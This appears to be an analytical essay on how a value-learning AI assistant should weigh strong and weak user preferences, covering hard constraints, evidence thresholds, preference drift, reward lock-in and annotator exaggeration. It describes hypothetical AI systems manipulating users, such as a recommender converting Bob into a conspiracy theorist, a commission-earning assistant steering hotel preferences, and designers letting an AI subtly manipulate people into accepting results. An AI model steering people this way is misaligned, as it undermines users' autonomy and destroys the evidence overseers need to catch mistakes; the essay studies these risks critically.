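
The strictest version is a *hard constraint*. The assistant sets a threshold, rules out every action that violates a preference whose margin exceeds the threshold, and picks the remaining action that best satisfies her other preferences. It would not share the results for any amount of money or convenience.

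A *heavy weight* is weaker, because enough weak preferences can together outweigh a strong one. The assistant adds up everything she wants, and preferences with larger margins count for more. If privacy has a weight of 100 and a convenient hotel has a weight of 1, then 101 convenient hotels outweigh her privacy.

A *high burden of proof for change* concerns how much evidence the assistant needs before it accepts that she has changed her mind. Suppose it starts with a 2% probability that she has reversed her view on the test results and a 40% probability that she has reversed her view on hotels. Suppose also that each answer she gives matches her current preference 85% of the time. Each contrary answer then multiplies the odds of a real reversal by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. One contrary answer about hotels raises the probability from 40% to 79%, while it takes three about the test results to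 reach the same figure. (If her answers about the test results are less noisy, fewer would be enough.)

A designer can make a value learner treat a preference as a strict constraint but require little evidence that the person has changed it. English law takes this approach to advance refusals of treatment, which doctors may not override but a competent patient can withdraw by word of mouth.

### How existing proposals use strength

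In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. He called these predicted wishes extrapolated volitions and described three things that make them hard to act on. *Spread* is unpredictability, such as a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse a banana if you had one and complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to you today.

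Strength matters when people's extrapolated wishes conflict. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one among 60%. He gave no formula, but if strengths add up, each member of the minority would have to care more than six times as much as each member of the majority. He also wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose, for example, there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought the system should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

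This supports the rule less than it seems to, because Yudkowsky measured strength after reflection, and a value learner can observe only what people feel now. In one of his examples, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts other people. In fact Fred hates Steve, believes hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count Fred's desire as part of what Fred really wants, however strong it is.

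Yudkowsky also partly withdrew his rules about strength in the same essay. He worried that they would make it too hard for humanity to agree to replace the programmers' first design, so he kept them only as features that a later system might adopt. Arbital's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes a system that acts only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes agree. The summary recommends this idea only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align a system with complicated goals.

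Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, set out a research agenda in 2019 that starts from the preferences people have now. His basic unit is a *partial preference*, a mental comparison between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich instead of poor, weighted by its intensity. An AI system would group similar partial preferences, extend them to new situations, and add them up by weight into a single utility function for that person. This version of the rule gives strong preferences heavy weight. For example, a strong preference against killing everyone would count heavily against any plan that required it, even if the plan did well on many smaller points.

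Armstrong would not weight preferences by intensity alone, though. He would give less weight to preferences about extreme and unfamiliar situations, such as what to do if plants turned out to be conscious, even if the person felt completely certain of those preferences. He would also raise or lower the weights based on people's wishes about their own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.

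Both proposals still need a rule for which moment's preferences count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a model in which a person's standards can change, sometimes because of what the AI system does. In its main example, Bob wants his recommender system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a believer. As a believer, he would want to see them all the time. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. The total is zero after two steps and positive after three, so a system that maximizes the sum of his satisfaction over three or more steps turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's preferences are strong both before and after the change, so their strength can't determine whether the system should follow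 his original preferences or his new ones.

Fixing Bob's original preference would prevent this. But if he was already a believer when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him one and try to convert him back if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking him again from time to time may not help, since a locked-in Bob would ask to stay as he is. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for such a system, based on people's original, current, final or idealised preferences, among others. Each could either lead to undesirable influence or make the system so cautious that it might do nothing.

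More recent proposals rely less on preference strength. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that a preference ranking looks the same whether someone puts career before relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure. They want AI systems to represent the reasons behind a value and its links to other values, so that the systems can tell lasting values from fads and addictions. They acknowledge that such methods are still mostly theoretical. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises RLHF for treating deep moral commitments and surface-level preferences alike. Adding strength ratings would only partly answer that criticism, because people may rate a response "much better" just for its headings.

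### What fixing strong preferences would achieve

A system that keeps asking the same question will eventually get a wrong answer by chance. Someone whose preference has a margin of 2σ contradicts it only about 2% of the time, but if her assistant asks every week, there is a 70% chance that she will contradict it at least once within a year, even if she never changes her mind. An assistant that always obeyed her latest answer might then send her test results to her family, which it could not undo. If it waited for three contrary answers in a row, the chance of a false alarm within the year would fall to about 0.06%. Waiting would do little for a preference with a margin of 0.25σ, because all three answers would be contrary in 6% of runs of three.

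This is a good argument for a high burden of proof but a weak one for a hard constraint, because noise gives the assistant reason to doubt a single answer, not to refuse every trade-off.

The rule could also protect people from manipulation. If a system scores its actions by what its user wants at the time, it can gain by making her easier to please. Scoring its actions by her original preference, whatever she later says, removes that direct gain. The system can still have an incentive to change her, as Carroll and colleagues show with the example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even though it would not make him happy. A system that maximised his original preference would push him into that life, which he would then hate, so his preferences would change as a side effect of giving him what he asked for.

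Fixing a few preferences also makes the assistant more predictable. The woman can read a short list of fixed preferences, check whether the assistant obeys it, and plan around it. She could not easily do that with a weighted sum of thousands of terms, where a few small changes might change the result. But this benefit comes from the list being short and clear, so she would get it just as well if she chose to include a weak preference.

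### When a strong preference should stay open

Fixing a preference saves the trouble of asking again and avoids the risk of changing it by mistake. The cost is that the assistant may go on obeying a preference that the person would have abandoned. Let q be the chance that she would reverse the preference on reflection, and L the loss from obeying it in that case. Let c be the cost of asking again, w the chance that asking leads to a wrong change, and L′ the loss from a wrong change. The assistant should fix the preference when

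qL < c + wL′.

In an example with invented numbers, the woman has only a 2% chance of changing her mind about keeping her test results secret. If she would change it, keeping them secret does 1,000 units of harm, because her sister might miss early treatment for a hereditary disease. Asking again does 5 units of harm and carries a 1% risk that the assistant wrongly records her consent, which would also do 1,000 units of harm. Fixing the preference has an expected harm of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, compared with 5 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 15 for asking again, so the strong preference should stay open.

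With hotels, there is a 40% chance that she would change her mind, but the loss from staying in the wrong place is only 10 units. As before, asking loses 5 units and carries a 5% risk of a wrong change. The expected loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4 from fixing the preference and 5 + 0.05 × 10 = 5.5 from asking, so the assistant should follow the preference it has on record. "Fixing" means only that the assistant stops asking, so it can still give up a convenient hotel for a much cheaper one.

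The table adds up the expected costs for both preferences, first with these stakes and then with 100 units at stake in each case.

| Policy | Stakes of 1,000 and 10 | Stakes of 100 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix both | 24 | 42 |
| Ask again about both | 20.5 | 16 |
| Fix the strong one, ask again about the weak one | 25.5 | 12 |
| Ask again about the strong one, fix the weak one | 19 | 46 |

Fixing the strong preference and reopening the weak one is the worst of the four policies in the first column and the best in the second. Margins are therefore a sensible guide when the stakes are equal. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad (L = L′) and q is larger than w, the assistant should ask again once the stakes exceed c/(q − w). That threshold is 500 units for the strong preference and about 14 for the weak one. The more stable a preference is, the higher the stakes must be to justify reopening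 it, but high enough stakes justify reopening any preference with q above w.

A small change in the numbers would reverse the conclusion about the test results. If the chance of a reversal were 1.4% instead of 2%, fixing the preference would be better, because it would lead to 14 units of loss and asking would lead to 15. A study would need more than 2,000 people in each group to reliably tell a 1% reversal rate from a 2% one, and none of the studies of repeated moral or medical choices came close to measuring individual preferences that precisely. The formula also assumes that asking again always uncovers a real change of mind. If it did so only 70% of the time, asking would avoid 14 units of loss but add 15, and the assistant should leave the preference alone.

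In this example the loss doesn't depend on the woman's margin, because her sister bears much of it. If the woman alone bore the loss, it would depend on how far her preference had moved past zero, and the random walk used earlier to model drift would give the average loss from obeying a four-year-old preference.

| Original margin | Average loss if all margins drift equally | Average loss if drift is proportional to the margin |
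|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 0.286σ | 0.021σ |
| 1σ | 0.083σ | 0.083σ |
| 2σ | 0.008σ | 0.167σ |

If all margins drift equally, an outdated weak preference causes more than 30 times as much loss on average as an outdated strong one, so the assistant should focus its questions on weak preferences. If drift grows in proportion to the margin, the strong preference causes eight times as much loss as the weak one, so the assistant should focus on strong preferences instead. We can't tell from existing studies of attitudes and treatment choices which assumption is closer to the truth.

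### Strong preferences that rest on mistakes or prejudice

A value learner built in 1800 that fixed people's strongest preferences might have protected slavery. Yudkowsky had this danger in mind when he argued that an AI system should look for practices that seem normal now but would horrify us if we understood more. He suggested keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school as possible examples. Edelman and colleagues add that a system that records only preference rankings would treat the rejection of slavery as an arbitrary change in taste, because it wouldn't record the reasons that persuaded people.

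Factual mistakes are the easier part of this problem. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they expect it to make them happy and respected, Armstrong's method would keep the wish for happiness and respect but drop the wish to date that person if dating them would not have that effect. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that an AI system should at least not worsen the factual errors that shape people's preferences, and may help correct them where the evidence is reliable. They explicitly exclude moral disagreement. Armstrong accepts that his method would give a bigoted person a bigoted utility function.

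A value learner could still let arguments change strong preferences if it required more proof to change stronger ones. But this would make fierce prejudices especially hard to change, and the people they harm would suffer for longer. It would be more reasonable to require the most proof only for preferences about a person's own life, such as which treatments to refuse.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) goes further, arguing that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction. It concludes that developers should not base constraints on preferences at all. AI systems should instead aim at competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to local preferences only inside those limits. Developers would then not need to measure anybody's margins, but someone would still have to choose the limits,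 and lawfulness would not have ruled out slavery in the many countries where it was legal. Yudkowsky similarly objected that supporters of short lists of moral principles rarely provide a way to recover if they chose the wrong ones.

### Exaggeration and comparisons between people

If a system protects strong preferences, people have a reason to say that all of theirs are strong. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that annotators who understand how a developer combines their preferences can gain by misreporting them.

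Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that under one existing method of combining preferences, a single annotator can make the result almost as bad as possible for the group by exaggerating a preference. In their example, the annotator disagrees with everyone else, and the exaggerated preference is about a feature that nobody cares about, including the annotator.

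They also prove that completely preventing exaggeration can greatly reduce average welfare. If a method makes honesty the best policy for each of k annotators, it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. The proof relies on a classic result about voting, which implies that such a method must either let one person decide everything or always choose between the same two options.

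Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest using the median of people's estimated preferences as a partial remedy for misreporting. Suppose four people favour an option by 1 unit and a fifth opposes it by 1 unit but claims to oppose it by 10. The false claim lowers the average from 0.6 to −1.2, but the median stays at 1. Under their full method, honesty is approximately each annotator's best strategy, and the results approach the best possible as the numbers of annotators and answers grow. This requires the developer to be able to adjust each feature of the AI system's behaviour independently.

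Exaggeration has little effect on the median because the median doesn't reflect how strongly people at the extremes feel. If three people favour an option by 0.1 units and two sincerely oppose it by 5, the median is still 0.1 in favour. Yudkowsky wanted a minority with strong preferences to be able to prevail in this kind of case, so using the median removes much of the reason for measuring strength.

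Another approach is to penalize exaggeration later. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes rewarding truthful workers by adjusting how much weight their feedback gets over time, which avoids the expense of paying them for each honest answer. This could work well if the platform can find out later who was right. On a moral question, however, it may only be able to compare people's answers with each other, which would make a sincere minority look dishonest. A system could also give everyone 100 points to divide among their preferences. People could then no longer claim that everything matters enormously, but they could still put all their points where they expected a close contest.

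Honest reports are hard to compare too. One common solution sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. Someone who cares equally about two things then has a margin of 0.5 on each, while someone who cares equally about 50 things has a margin of 0.02. The first person's preferences look 25 times as strong, even if both people feel equally strongly. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong considers weighting people's utilities by intensity and adding them, and raises a different problem. Many people have preferences about how others live, such as a wish to spread their religion. If the system counts only intensity, a zealot's wish to convert a neighbour could outweigh the neighbour's wish to be left alone.

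These objections are much weaker when an assistant serves one person and the decision affects nobody else. The woman gains little by misleading her own assistant about hotels, and the assistant doesn't have to compare her preferences with anyone else's.

### Constraints that cannot all hold

Even honest and well-founded constraints can be impossible to satisfy together. Many of the Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees whom Ginges and colleagues surveyed said nothing could justify compromises over the same territory. Even when any given pair of constraints is unlikely to conflict, some conflict becomes likely as constraints accumulate. Suppose any two people's constraints have a 1% chance of being incompatible, independently of other pairs. Ten constraints form 45 pairs, so the chance that none conflict is 0.99⁴⁵, or about 64%. With fifty constraints, there are 1,225 pairs, and the chance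 is below one in 100,000.

One person can have the same problem over time. Carroll and colleagues considered letting an AI system act only if every version of the person, including those the system might bring about, would find the result at least as good as that of doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes the test. When constraints come from several people, even doing nothing may violate some of them.

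Armstrong observed that preferences are rarely so opposed that no compromise exists. In his example, an altruist with murderous urges could do charity work and play aggressive online games. This is a good defence of giving strong preferences heavy weights, but it doesn't work for hard constraints, because a compromise requires each side to give something up. Absolute constraints also cause trouble under risk, even when only one person holds them. A designer who wants hard constraints therefore needs either very few of them or a way of deciding which to relax first.

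### Steering the negotiable preferences

Calling a weak preference "negotiable" could mean that the assistant may satisfy it less in return for something the person values more, or that the assistant may talk her out of it. An assistant that earns a commission from one hotel chain might profit from changing her preferences, and weak ones are the easiest to change. Kanwal and Tran note that people's own choices most often change their preferences when those preferences are initially weak or uncertain. An assistant could exploit this by repeatedly booking hotels far from the station until she came to like them.

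Each change of this kind may be trivial, but weak preferences about food, company, news and how to spend an evening shape much of daily life. A system could therefore change how someone spends most of her days without altering any of her deepest convictions.

A fixed threshold creates a similar problem for strong preferences. If the assistant treats preferences with margins above 2σ as constraints, it can make one negotiable by lowering its margin from 2.1σ to 1.9σ. It might not need to change her mind to do this, since it could ask when she was tired and her answers were noisier. If a preference's weight rises gradually with its margin, the assistant gains less from lowering the margin slightly.

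Armstrong's agenda shows that steering can tempt well-meaning designers too. He expected people to react badly if a machine told them what they really preferred, even if it was right. He suggested involving them in the process, but added that designers who were confident the result was safe might want the AI system to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. Such manipulation would destroy useful evidence, because a person's refusal to accept the result is one of the few signs that the system has made a mistake.

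Kanwal and Tran would instead limit how far and how fast an AI system may shift someone's preferences, relative to how they would have developed under a baseline such as minimal intervention. As with misleading wording, the same shift reverses weak preferences more easily than strong ones, so a better limit would also include the number of preferences reversed. Their formula compares average preferences under the system and the baseline, so the limit wouldn't rule out a system equally likely to push someone hard in either direction.

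A small margin may not mean that a person is willing to trade. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Someone may choose Lisbon over Barcelona without preferring it, and no amount of data on such choices would reveal a preference. An assistant could test for this by offering the woman €10 off the trip to Barcelona. If she were nearly indifferent, the discount should settle the matter. If she still can't decide, the assistant has no basis for inferring how much of one trip she would exchange for the other. As with the choices between kidney patients, a close decision can also have a great deal at stake for somebody else.

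### Scheduled review and asking first

If an assistant reviews preferences regularly, its designer doesn't have to decide once and for all which ones are fixed. The best interval depends on how preferences drift. If every margin drifts by 0.5σ a year, a preference with a margin of mσ has about a 2% chance of having reversed after m² years. The assistant would then review a 2σ preference every four years, a 1σ preference every year and a 0.25σ preference about every three weeks. It should probably skip most of the last group, because few weak preferences are worth that many questions. If drift is instead proportional to the margin, the chance reaches 2% after one year for every preference, so they should all have the same schedule. Until researchers know more about drift, a designer could have the assistant review important preferences every year, whatever their margin.

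If a review finds that someone's answer has changed, an AI system could follow the old preference, the new one, an average of the two or neither. Keswani and colleagues, who consider these options, say the choice depends on whether the change is arbitrary or reflects new values. To find out, the system could ask for the person's reasons and, as with advance directives, repeat the original question on another day.

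Another option is to ask first whenever a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. This policy has the lowest total loss in the invented example with unequal stakes, and it requires only a rough estimate of each person's margin. Yudkowsky similarly wanted an early AI system to leave a problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, when people's wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the less certain a system is about someone's preferences, the more it should favour actions that keep that person's options open. An assistant unsure about the genetic results could keep them private for now and tell the woman that her sister may need to know by a certain date.

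The strength of a preference could still help the assistant interpret an answer, alongside other tests. Ghafouri and colleagues propose treating annotators' answers according to why they vary. Developers would exclude or give less weight to answers with no preference behind them, rewrite questions whose wording determines the answer, and keep genuine preferences even if they were weak. Evidence that a preference is genuine would include the annotator giving the same answer over time and across equivalent wordings, and acting in line with it. A mild preference for quiet hotels could pass all these tests, while an answer given once in anger might fail them.

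Reviews and questions share a weakness, since the system being checked may have shaped the answers. Once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he will confirm at every review that he wants more of them. Kanwal and Tran also note that asking about a preference can help form it. A review would therefore be more convincing if someone other than the assistant's developer wrote the questions and the user could compare her new answers with those she gave before she started using the assistant.
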